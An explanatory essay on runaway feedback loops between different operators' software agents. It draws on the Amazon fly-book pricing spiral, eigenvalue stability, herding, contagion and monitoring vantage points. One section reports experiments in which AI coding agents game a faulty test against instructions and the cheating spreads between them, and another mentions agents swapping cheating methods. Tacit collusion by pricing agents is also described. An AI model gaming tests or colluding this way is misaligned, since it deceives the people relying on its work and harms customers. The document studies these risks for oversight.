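# Detecting runaway feedback between AI agents run by different operators

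## How a feedback loop forms between agents run by different operators

Businesses leave a growing share of repeated decisions to software, such as what price to ask for a book, when to sell a share, or which video to show next. Two such programs with different owners can start reacting to each other, each adjusting its output in response to the other's latest output. This creates a feedback loop that neither owner designed and that both may be unaware of. Most of these loops are harmless, and ordinary competition consists largely of them. In some, though, each reaction is larger than the change that triggered it, so prices, trades or content drift far from what either owner intended, even though both programs work as configured.

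An agent, here, is software that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and can change or stop it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, focuses on agents that run a language model through a repeated cycle of planning, acting and observing, but it also classes self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation as AI agents. Simple agents matter here because the best-documented small loop between two operators required only two multiplications.

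### The Making of a Fly

In April 2011 a postdoc in the biologist Michael Eisen's Berkeley lab went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology from 1992. Eisen wrote in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that the site listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping. He first suspected a joke, but the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, had received over 8,000 and over 125,000 customer ratings in the previous year. When Eisen checked the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million, and by that evening bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57.

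The ratios between the two prices showed how the loop worked. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both ratios were exactly the same the next day. Eisen thought profnath's motive was easy to guess, since a seller who has the book wants to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Bordeebook's markup was harder to explain, because a seller who always charges more should get no orders. Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook had listed the book without having a copy, trusting its better ratings to attract a buyer. To fill an order, it would have to buy profnath's copy, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. This remains a guess, because neither seller nor Amazon answered questions from the press.

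Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011). The peak was $23,698,655.93, on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had finally checked it, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much.

The reset did not remove the loop. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back at $237.19 on 23 April, and two days later CNN found a new copy at $976.98. One round of repricing a day at the old factors could not have produced that fourfold rise, so the timing or the rules had probably changed.

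### Loop gain

*Feedback Systems*, a control engineering textbook (Åström and Murray, 2006), defines feedback as a connection between two or more systems in which each influences the other. This makes cause-and-effect reasoning circular, so the systems have to be analysed together, and their combined behaviour is often counterintuitive. A feedback loop between operators fits this definition, with the added condition that an agent's output changes its own later input through agents that other people run. The agents don't need to exchange messages. Profnath and bordeebook, for example, interacted only through the prices they posted on Amazon.

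Negative feedback counteracts a disturbance. In a steam engine's centrifugal governor, for example, a rise in speed makes two spinning balls swing outward, and their linkage closes the throttle, which slows the engine. Positive feedback amplifies a disturbance, as when a rise in bordeebook's price raised profnath's, which raised bordeebook's again.

Whether a positive feedback loop runs away depends on its gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop. When each step multiplies by a factor, the gain is the product of those factors. Here it was 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. Eisen notes that prices will run away if two sellers adjust to each other by factors whose product exceeds 1.

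The reported prices are consistent with this growth rate. When the postdoc found the listing, bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million (1.270589 times profnath's), and ten rounds of growth at 1.2684 bring that to $23.7 million, the observed peak. The same rate gives a rough estimate of how long the loop had run before anyone saw it. A price that starts at $100 reaches 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars after n rounds, passing $2 million in round 42 and $23 million in round 52. At one round a day, the two programs would have been repricing for about six weeks when the postdoc found the listing. Nobody outside the two companies knows the real starting price, but doubling it shortens the estimate by only about three rounds.

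A runaway loop is one whose gain stays above 1 until a hard limit or something outside the loop stops it. When the gain is below 1, temporary disturbances die away, but the loop can still magnify lasting changes. For example, if one seller's costs rise permanently by $1 and the loop has a gain of 0.9, the price rises by $1, then by another 90 cents, then 81 cents, and so on, for a total of $10. A loop can also settle at a bad point without running away, as when pricing agents settle well above the competitive level.

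At a gain of exactly 1, prices drift steadily instead of exploding or settling. In *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, Hern (2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could set rules to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals. If two sellers both use that rule, their prices fall by $2 per round until one reaches a floor.

Gain can also be negative, which means a disturbance returns with the opposite sign and the system swings back and forth. At a gain of −0.5, each swing is half as big as the last and the system calms down, while at −1.2 the swings grow. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical energy market that would swing in this way. Shopping agents all switch to the cheapest supplier, the surge in demand leads that supplier to raise its price, the agents all move to the next one, and the cycle repeats.

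### Many agents

With more than two agents there are many possible trips round the system, and a single product no longer describes it. The usual tool is a matrix. Suppose that at each step every agent puts out a number, such as a price, and write all the numbers at step t as a list x(t). If each agent's next number is a weighted sum of the current ones, then

x(t+1) = A x(t)

where A is a square table of weights. The entry in row i and column j is the strength of agent i's response to agent j, so row i is the whole of agent i's rule. (Fixed amounts, like the $1 discount, add a constant to the equation. If the market has a resting point, x then stands for the distance from it and the same A applies.)

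The lecture notes for Harvard's *Linear Algebra and Vector Analysis* start with one variable, x(t+1) = λx(t), whose solution is x(t) = λᵗx(0). The solution shrinks toward zero if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1. For many agents, the eigenvalues of the matrix A take the place of λ. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which A multiplies a particular pattern of values at each step, leaving their proportions unchanged. Almost any disturbance contains some of every pattern, and the pattern with the largest factor eventually dominates. The system therefore runs away when the largest absolute eigenvalue of A exceeds 1.

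For the two booksellers, the matrix A has rows (0, 0.9983) and (1.270589, 0). Its largest eigenvalue is 1.126, which is the growth factor per step if both sellers update at the same time. A full trip round the loop takes two steps, so the growth factor per loop is 1.126 squared, or 1.268, as before.

The matrix is useful when loops overlap, because loops that would each die out alone can run away together. Take three sellers, each of whom raises its price by 60 cents for every dollar that either of the other two adds. Any loop between two of them has a gain of 0.36, and a loop through all three has a gain of 0.216. These are all below 1, so someone who inspected the loops one at a time would pass them all. But if all three prices start a dollar too high, each seller reacts to two rises at once and adds $1.20, then $1.44. The rises keep growing by a factor of 1.2, which is the matrix's largest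 eigenvalue.

A similar loop can form between banks that lend to one another, because one bank's losses reduce the value of its lenders' assets. *Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2016) models this with a matrix whose entry for banks i and j is i's exposure to j divided by i's capital. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, the system damps shocks. If it is above 1, the system can amplify them, depending on how quickly losses raise the banks' chances of default. Instability requires closed chains of lending. A single closed chain amplifies shocks if the product of its entries exceeds 1, but, as with the three sellers, several overlapping chains can do so together even when none would alone.

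Bardoscia and colleagues then used 2013 data on the 50 largest European banks to simulate adding loans between them. In each of 100 runs, they started with a network without closed chains, added links at random, and rebalanced the loans after each addition to keep every bank's total interbank lending and borrowing the same. In some runs, the network became unstable when only 3% of the possible links existed, even though each bank's own measure of its risk had not changed. The links were partly reconstructed because the real exposures are confidential and usually available only to regulators. The study therefore shows that such a transition can happen with realistic lending and borrowing totals, but it is weaker evidence of how close the actual European network came to it.

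### What an operator can know from its own rule

An operator knows its own row of A but generally nothing about the other rows, so it cannot tell whether the system is stable. For example, profnath's rule sets its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price. This is about as cautious as a pricing rule can be, but its effect depends on the other seller's multiplier, which profnath does not set.

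| Other seller's factor | Loop gain | A $100 price after 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.948 | about $6 |
| 1.00 | 0.998 | about $92 |
| 1.05 | 1.048 | about $1,157 |
| 1.270589 | 1.268 | about $23.4 million |

The tipping point comes when the other seller charges 1.0017 times profnath's price. If the other seller matches profnath's price, the system is stable in the mathematical sense that prices fall towards zero, though halving them takes about 400 rounds. If it adds even half a percent, prices run away, even though profnath's rule is unchanged. Bordeebook's markup would not have caused a runaway if its rival had undercut it by 25%, because the gain would have been 0.95 and prices would have fallen. It therefore seems wrong to look for one faulty program in this case, because the instability came from the combination of the two rules.

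Any linear system of this kind is safe if every row meets a local condition: its weights, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 1. The largest eigenvalue must then be below 1, whatever the connections look like. Profnath's row met this condition, but Bordeebook's could not if Eisen is right about its business, because a reseller that buys at another seller's price has to charge more than that price. One such row voids the guarantee for the whole system. Bardoscia and colleagues report that row totals for the European banks from 2008 to 2013 ranged from close to zero up to between 2.5 and 6 at the 95th percentile, so judging stability required looking at the network itself.

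Testing an agent on its own before release can also miss harm that arises from its interactions with other agents. In an essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues argue that AI agents can each function in line with their goals and still produce harmful behaviour as a group. They found no framework that required or even enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other laboratories.

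Agents built on language models make the problem somewhat worse, because their operators may not know even how strongly their own agents respond to others. A repricing script uses a factor that someone typed in. A language-model agent told to "stay competitive" has an average response to a rival's price that nobody wrote down, and the same input does not always produce the same output. Reid and colleagues call the difference between what an operator specifies and what the agent does at runtime the specification-execution gap. An update to the underlying model could presumably change the response even if the operator changes nothing.

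### Structure and symptoms

An operator cannot work out a loop's structure, the matrix of which agents react to which and how strongly, from its own rule. But its agent may take daily readings of the numbers the loop produces. Profnath's program, for example, had to fetch bordeebook's price to undercut it, and a log of those readings would have shown the price rising more than fivefold in a week.

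However, a list of a rival's prices does not by itself show whether a feedback loop is contributing to a price increase. The rival's price for an out-of-print book may climb because copies are getting scarce, or jump because someone mistyped a digit. In a loop, it climbs partly because of the operator's own earlier price changes.

An observer can sometimes infer the structure of a feedback loop from its symptoms. Eisen did so in a few days from a public web page, without access to either seller's software, and could soon predict the prices to five significant digits. The case was unusually easy because there were only two sellers, they used fixed price multipliers, and several hours passed between one seller's price change and the other's response, so each ratio was visible on the page. Eisen expected the pattern to be harder to work out with more than two sellers.

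Both sellers had all the data Eisen had. Each also knew its own pricing rule and could have ended the episode in a minute, but neither had a reason to look at one title among thousands. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold repricing software, told CNN that nobody can manage prices by hand with more than 100 items on sale. The people who did notice had wanted a copy of the book and then became curious, but they had no control over either price.

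### Delays, limits and buyers

The linear equation describes a loop whose gain is the same at every price and time, but the gain of a real loop varies. For instance, a small loss barely changes a healthy bank's chance of default, but the same loss changes it a great deal when the bank is close to insolvency. A system like that can absorb small shocks for years and then amplify a large one, so a quiet history is only modest evidence of safety.

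In a loop like the booksellers', a longer wait between rounds doesn't change the gain, but it gives people more time to intervene. Assuming a starting price of $100, the booksellers' climb took 52 rounds, or more than seven weeks at one round a day. Repricing software could already change prices a few times an hour in 2011, and at four rounds an hour the same climb would take 13 hours. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the field, identifies speed as the distinguishing feature of episodes like the 2010 flash crash in US shares, in which trading algorithms acted much faster than the people overseeing them. Reid and colleagues list mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction among the controls a venue can impose.

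Delay can destabilize a negative feedback loop. Suppose an agent fully corrects any deviation from a target as soon as it sees one. With fresh data, a deviation of 1 is gone after one step. With data one step old, the agent keeps correcting an error that has already disappeared, and the deviation cycles through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 indefinitely. With data two steps old, it runs 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, and the swings keep growing. A mandatory delay may therefore calm a spiral of rising prices but destabilize a market in which agents were correcting one another's errors. Anyone imposing a delay would want to know which kind of loop prevails in that market.

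Caps are simpler, and a cap set by one operator is enough. Rosenman called their absence in the fly-book case "a very basic mistake", since a cap in a seller's software stops the bidding at a chosen price. If profnath had set a maximum of $200, its price could not have gone higher, whatever rule bordeebook used, and profnath would not have needed to know that a loop existed. With the markup bordeebook actually used, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254. However, a cap also hides the loop. Prices that stay at $200 and $254 look like a calm market, but the gain just below the cap is still 1.27, and prices start climbing again as soon as someone raises the cap.

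Human buyers did not slow the loop, even though hardly anyone pays a million dollars for a textbook with used copies at $35.54. Neither pricing rule, as far as Eisen could reconstruct them, took any account of sales, and a refusal to buy only restrains prices if the seller's agent responds to it. Buyers did protect themselves, which is why the survey can call the episode amusing and "fortunately harmless". Once buyers delegate their shopping to agents too, they may stop restraining prices at all. In the energy market that Reid and colleagues imagine, the customers' agents start the price swings by all switching at the same signal.

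## How runaway loops differ from herding, contagion and collusion

Agents with different operators can all misbehave at once without any loop between them. If twenty shops' pricing agents raise the price of umbrellas on the same morning, they may be reacting to one another, or they may all have read the same weather forecast. The difference matters because a measure that stops one of these patterns can be useless against another.

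Three other patterns can look like a runaway loop, whose gain stays above 1:

- **Herding** is many agents acting alike, either because they copy one another or because they respond in the same way to the same signal.
- **Contagion** is the spread of an error, instruction or habit from agent to agent.
- **Tacit collusion** is a price held above the competitive level by sellers who have made no agreement.

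Economists often use "herding" more narrowly. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) counts an investor as herding only if seeing other people's decisions changes her own. It calls a common reaction to public news "spurious herding" and treats it as efficient. Here "herding" covers both, because they look the same from outside at first. Runaway loops, herding, contagion and collusion can also occur together, and some of the cases below fit two of them.

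### Holding one agent fixed

A simple experiment helps to separate the four: hold one agent's output fixed, leave everything else alone, and see what the other agents do.

A runaway loop stops if one agent's output is held fixed. If someone had fixed profnath's price at $100, bordeebook's program would have set its own price at $127.06 and left it there.

Herding on a common signal continues after one agent is frozen. If ten funds' agents are selling shares because interest rates rose, freezing one leaves the other nine selling, because none of them was reacting to the frozen one.

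With copying, the effect of freezing an agent depends on which agent it is and when it is frozen. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe investors who decide in turn, each of whom has a private hint about whether an investment is good and sees what earlier investors did. Once those who invested outnumber those who declined by two, everyone afterwards invests regardless of their own hint. Freezing the hundredth investor changes nothing, while freezing one of the first two might have led everyone after them to the opposite choice. If each hint is right 55% of the time, the herd settles on the wrong choice about 43% of the time, so investors do hardly better than if each had followed only their own hint.

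Freezing the agent that started a contagion prevents new effects from that agent but doesn't end the contagion, because the agents already affected keep what they picked up and can pass it on.

Tacit collusion unravels when one seller's price is frozen. Suppose two sellers charge $12 for something that competition would push down to $10. Neither undercuts the other because each agent has learned that rivals match price cuts, as in an example from Reid and colleagues. If one seller's price is frozen at $12, it can no longer match a cut, so the other can drop to $11.50 and take its customers. An agent that learned its pricing by trial and error may need many rounds to discover this, so a short freeze could end before it does.

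The test gives a less clear result when loops overlap. If four sellers each add 60 cents for every dollar that any of the others adds, their price increases grow by a factor of 1.8 per step. With one seller frozen, the increases still grow by a factor of 1.2, and they die out only once a second seller is frozen. So a slowdown after one freeze is a sign of a loop, even if the growth doesn't stop.

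An operator can run this test without anyone else's data or permission by keeping its own agent's output unchanged for a few rounds. The test only covers loops that pass through that agent, which are the ones the operator can break.

### The traces they leave

Usually nobody has frozen anything, and an observer has only records of what the agents did. Each pattern tends to leave a different trace in those records, but other behavior, some of it innocent, can leave a similar one.

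| Pattern | Typical trace | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | Values that grow by a similar factor each round, so the steps get bigger | A shortage that keeps getting worse |
| Herding on a common signal | Many agents acting at nearly the same time, with no consistent leader | Copying too fast for the timestamps to show |
| Contagion | A spreading front, with agents changing soon after those they are connected to | Connected agents that resemble each other and fail for the same reason |
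| Tacit collusion | Stable prices that costs don't explain | A runaway loop resting against a price cap |

An alarm for sudden price changes might catch a runaway loop, but it would miss years of tacit collusion. Operators would have little reason to report the collusion because, as Reid and colleagues point out, it usually benefits them and harms their customers.

Herding is hard to identify from trading records. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) noted that earlier empirical work had labeled clusters of similar trades as herding, although a public announcement can produce the same clusters. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest removing the effect of public news and then checking whether the trades are still correlated. They think it may be impossible to learn much more without data on what the traders expected.

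The shape of a burst can also help show whether it started inside the group or came from an outside shock. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* models people whose actions prompt further actions by others, and finds that activity builds up before a peak that arises within the group. An outside shock should have no such build-up. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) applied a similar model to daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos and found hundreds of thousands of bursts, whose decay rates fell into three classes. But *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions* (2009), a reply to that work, showed that the decay rates fitted to individual bursts overlap between classes. The method therefore seems better suited to describing many bursts than to diagnosing one.

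### An experiment on contagion

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The study consists of 17 experiments on six commercial models, with designs and predictions registered in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, where an agent that worked for several rounds is counted once per round.

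Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

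Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating would spread. Each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

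The last comparison fits a spreading front, but it doesn't prove that agents influenced each other, since neighbours were stuck on the same faulty test. In Vaid's separate check, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though they had seen no cheating to copy, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. So some of the cheating in the networks was probably a shared response to a test that looked impossible. The stronger evidence for contagion comes from the experiments that changed only what the record showed.

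The spread was also far from universal. In the networks that worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, tested outside the networks, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A population that mixed models might therefore include some that keep cheating from spreading, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

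Removing the source didn't fully undo the effect. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In this setting, the habit seems to have persisted mostly in the agent's working memory, so restarting affected agents may help more than silencing the agent that started the cheating.

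Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding the cheating rate in the networks to 12% after three rounds, rather than 30%.

Contagion is harder to tell from a shared disposition outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of agents that used a message board to exchange ways of cheating. The agents probably would not have found the board if they had not already been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they learned from one another.

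### An experiment on spontaneous agreement

Copying can itself form a loop. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) studied groups of language-model agents choosing between two options when they had no reason to prefer either. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the set-up. Half the agents start with each option, and the options have meaningless names such as "k" and "z". The program picks one agent at random, shows it what every other agent currently supports, and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt doesn't ask for agreement, and the agents remember nothing from earlier rounds.

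De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, so a 55–45 split gives m = 0.1. The function tanh is S-shaped, has a slope of 1 at zero, and flattens out at −1 and 1. The number β, which the paper calls the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority.

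For a small lead, β works like a loop gain: if the group leans by m, the next agents to choose lean by about βm on average. A chance lead fades if β is below 1 and grows until the curve flattens if β is above 1. With β = 2, a 55–45 split makes the next agent choose the leading option about 60% of the time, and the group moves towards a 98–2 split. Random variation can then bring a small group to full agreement, but a larger group needs a larger β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size.

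For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is rough because the timing result at 1,000 agents comes from a single run.

The reason β falls isn't settled. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the models read a clear majority correctly in a group of any size but lose track of a narrow one in a long list. However, the preprint found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks.

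So this is herding by copying, and for a while it is also a runaway loop, which can grow no further once all the agents agree. Freezing one agent out of 50 would hardly reveal the loop, because each agent is only one name on a long list. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran something closer to the test on a larger scale, adding "stubborn" agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 ordinary ones and later removing them. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, 35 stubborn agents moved a group running Gemma 3 27B away from its usual answer, and the group did not return to it after they were removed. On renewable against non-renewable energy, the group returned to its usual answer even after 225 stubborn agents had argued for the other one.

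Stopping a loop's growth therefore doesn't always undo its effects. The result also shows a risk in the test itself, which can move the whole group if it holds enough agents at an unusual value.

### Model monoculture

Agents run by different operators can also act alike because many of them depend on the same underlying model or on very similar ones, a condition called model monoculture. Reid and colleagues expect it to arise by accident, as organisations buy from the same few providers. An operator generally can't see which model another firm's agent uses unless the rules of a shared platform require disclosure.

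*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of populations in which every agent follows the response probabilities of the same model. Random pairs of agents each name one of two words, score points if the words match, and remember their last five encounters. Above a certain size, a population that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

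Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, so testing one agent would not have predicted which word its population chose.

Two large populations running on the same model could therefore reach the same outcome without any contact. Someone watching both would see a strong correlation and might suspect contagion. To rule that out, they would need to know which models the agents ran on.

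### Hard cases

Suppose many trading agents share a model and all sell when bad news arrives. This is herding on a common signal. But their sales also lower the price, and because they all read the price, the fall makes them sell more. If each agent responds to a 1% fall by selling enough to lower the price another 0.01%, then 50 agents together lower it another 0.5%, a gain of 0.5. At that gain, a 2% fall caused by the news grows to 4% in total. With 120 agents following the same rule, the gain is 1.2, and the price keeps falling until something stops it.

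Monoculture matters here because identical responses add up. If 30 of the 120 agents ran on a different model that bought when the price fell, as strongly as the others sold, the gain would be 0.6, and the 2% fall would grow to 5% and then stop.

The simple test fails in this case. Freezing one of 120 agents lowers the gain only from 1.2 to 1.19, so the selling continues and an observer would wrongly conclude that it was only herding. It works better to freeze the price that all the agents read, so that they keep seeing the last price from before the fall. Any selling that continues is then a response to the news, and the selling that stops was caused by the loop. In practice there will usually be some of each. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* describes outside shocks and internal dynamics as intimately entangled most of the time.

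A retry storm can start when one firm's support agent sends a query to another firm's agent, gets no answer in time, and sends it again. The second agent opens a new case for each copy and asks for details, and the first treats each request as a new problem. If each message leads to 1.5 messages one round later, a single query has become over 3,000 messages per round after 20 rounds. This is a runaway loop because if either agent stops sending messages, the storm ends once the other has worked through its queue. It can look like contagion because an error seems to pass back and forth. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how often an agent may act, which would cap the storm, though the two agents could keep exchanging messages at the permitted rate.

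If each message led to exactly one reply, the gain would be 1 and the exchange would continue forever without growing. That is not a runaway loop by the definition used here, although both firms would keep paying for it.

If a hundred customers' agents all retry when one supplier's system goes down, they are herding, because they are all responding to the same signal. The herding becomes a loop if the retries keep the system from recovering, which triggers more retries.

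A feedback loop can oscillate without growing. In the energy market that Reid and colleagues imagine, shopping agents keep switching to whichever supplier is cheapest. The switching would stop if every supplier's price were held fixed, so this is a feedback loop. But the swings can't grow once every customer switches each time. If they started small and grew until they involved every customer, this was a runaway loop that has reached its limit, but if they were the same size from the start, it was never a runaway loop.

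A monitor that looks for extreme prices could miss an oscillation. A price that alternates between $8 and $12 sets no new records after the first cycle, and its average stays at $10. Counting how often the price reverses direction would reveal the pattern within a few cycles.

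## What operators, venues, model providers, regulators and outsiders can each see

In the fly-book episode, Eisen could only watch the price spiral. The sellers could have stopped it, but they weren't looking. Amazon presumably had a record of every price change.

Here, a party's vantage point means the data it has, how soon it gets them, what reason it has to look at them, and what it can stop. Whether the data arrive soon enough depends on the pace of the loop. At the booksellers' gain of 1.2684 per round and one round a day, the price becomes 5.3 times higher between weekly checks, which is alarming but leaves time to act. At four rounds an hour, it becomes 2.6 times higher between hourly checks. Between daily checks, it would become about 8 billion times higher or, more likely, reach some limit first.

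The table gives typical positions. "Venue" here means the company that runs the exchange or marketplace.

| Party | Data | How soon | Reason to look | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own agent's rule, inputs and outputs | At once, if anyone reads the logs | Its own losses, if it has any | Its own agent |
| Counterparty | The same, for the agent on the other side | At once, if anyone reads the logs | Its own losses, though its interests may be opposed | Its own agent |
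| Venue | Every account's orders, prices or posts on its site | At once | Reputation and legal duties, set against fees | Any account, or all activity on its site |
| Broker or payment firm | Its clients' orders or payments, often across several venues | As each deal goes through | Bad debts and fraud | Its clients' orders or payments |
| Model provider | Prompts and outputs of the customers it hosts | At once, in principle | Misuse of its model | Access to the model |
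| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it collect | Often days or months later | A legal mandate | Firms and, in some sectors, whole markets |
| Outside observer | Public prices and posts | At once | Curiosity, a story, a purchase | Nothing directly |

### The argument that nobody notices

A simple argument suggests that no one will catch a runaway loop between different operators' agents:

1. Each operator sees only its own agent.
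2. A feedback loop is a property of the connections between agents.
3. So no operator can identify a loop.
4. A party with records from many operators could identify it.
5. But no such party has both a reason to look and the power to act.

As a general argument, this is too pessimistic in several places. If all of it were true, loops would end only when they hit a limit or when someone found them by chance, which is a fair description of the fly-book case.

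### What operators can see

An operator can see its own agents and any outputs of other agents that reach them as inputs. Reid and colleagues note that major retailers run systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. The operator of such a system can log those prices, but it can't see the rules that set them, or its rivals' logs and monitoring.

An operator may also not know that its agent is talking to another agent. A company whose customer-service agent talks to the public may believe it controls every agent in the system, but customers can send agents of their own.

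An operator can suspect a loop without seeing all the connections that form it. If the loop passes through its agent, the agent's own changes come back to it, and in a runaway loop they come back larger. Suppose a rival's price goes from $100 to $127, $161 and $204. The rises are $27, $34 and $43, each about 1.27 times the last, whereas a steady drift would add the same amount each time. If the fly book started at $100, an alert that fired after three increasingly large rises would have gone off while the book still cost about $200. A worsening shortage would sometimes set off the same alert, but the operator could then check for a loop by freezing its own price for a few rounds.

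This works much less well when many agents are involved. In the earlier example of 120 trading agents, an operator that froze a single agent would learn almost nothing. But an operator that ran 48 of them could pause them all, which would bring the gain down from 1.2 to 0.72, and the fall would die out. So an operator can identify a loop between a few agents, but generally can't identify one spread over many small operators. A market with a few large operators is somewhere in between.

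The more common obstacle is probably that operators have little reason to look. A seller who asks $18 million for a book loses very little if the book wasn't going to sell that week anyway. A firm caught in a retry storm pays for every message, so it will want to find the cause, but a seller that benefits from tacit collusion earns more if it doesn't investigate.

False alarms are a bigger problem for sellers with many titles. If an alert wrongly flags 0.1% of a seller's 100,000 titles each day, the seller gets 100 false alarms a day, and someone will soon turn the alert off. It seems better for the alert to pause repricing on the flagged title than to call a person, since a mistaken pause does little harm.

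The counterparty has the same view from its own side, so two operators who shared information could quickly find out whether their agents were in a runaway loop. The two booksellers, for example, would only have had to multiply their pricing factors. But competitors have good reasons not to exchange pricing rules, and competition law may forbid it. Reid and colleagues suggest a more limited arrangement in which each organisation signs the records of its own agents' actions and a shared identity system links the records across organisations. That would help investigators reconstruct a loop afterwards, but by itself it wouldn't warn anyone while the loop was running.

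### Parties with records from many operators

A venue has the best view of any loop that runs entirely through it, because it receives every order or price along with the account and time. Reid and colleagues suggest that it look for synchronised price moves, bids that reinforce one another, and correlated responses from supposedly independent accounts.

One of a venue's blind spots is a loop that crosses venues. If one agent reads prices on site A and posts its own on site B, while a second agent does the reverse, each site's records contain only half the loop, and both halves look like ordinary repricing.

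The other is that one operator can run many accounts. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, according to Reid and colleagues. A loop's growth is still visible, because prices or posts multiply no matter who owns the accounts. But it's harder to know whom to contact, and whether the loop runs between different operators or only between one operator's agents.

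Brokers and payment firms can follow activity across venues, but only for their own clients. A broker that lends to its clients loses money when they can't repay, so it has a direct reason to watch their positions. It can also refuse an order before the order reaches an exchange.

Payment firms have recently started to identify agents. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that it lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase. A payment firm could use this to notice, say, 50,000 shopping agents switching electricity supplier in one afternoon. It would miss any loop that produces no payments, probably including the fly book loop.

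A provider that hosts a language model processes the prompts and outputs of every customer's agent, so in principle it could detect thousands of agents deciding to sell before most of their orders reached an exchange. It also knows which of those agents share a model, which is necessary for distinguishing monoculture from contagion.

A model provider learns what an agent's action did only if the result appears in a later prompt. For example, it may see an agent's order to sell 500 shares but not that the operator's software then blocked it. If two customers' agents bargain with each other, both sides of the conversation may pass through the provider's servers under separate accounts, with nothing to connect them. Customers who run an openly released model on their own machines don't appear in the provider's records.

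Confidentiality is likely to be a bigger obstacle than missing data. Business customers generally expect a provider not to read their traffic, and a provider that warned one trading firm about other firms' orders would leak information those firms trusted it to protect. Totals, such as the number of agents that issued a sell order in the last minute, are less sensitive because they reveal little about any one customer when there are many. But a provider's job is to serve a model, and it isn't obvious why it would watch share prices or electricity tariffs. Reid and colleagues divide the controls for shared environments between the deploying organisations and the framework that binds them, which gives the model provider no role of its own.

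The provider can cut off a customer or change the model, but either step affects everything the affected customers' agents do. A sudden change to a model used by thousands of businesses could itself become a common signal that all their agents act on.

Regulators can obtain data that nobody else can. For instance, they can usually see the interbank exposures that Bardoscia and colleagues had to partly reconstruct. Such data tend to arrive slowly and cover one sector at a time.

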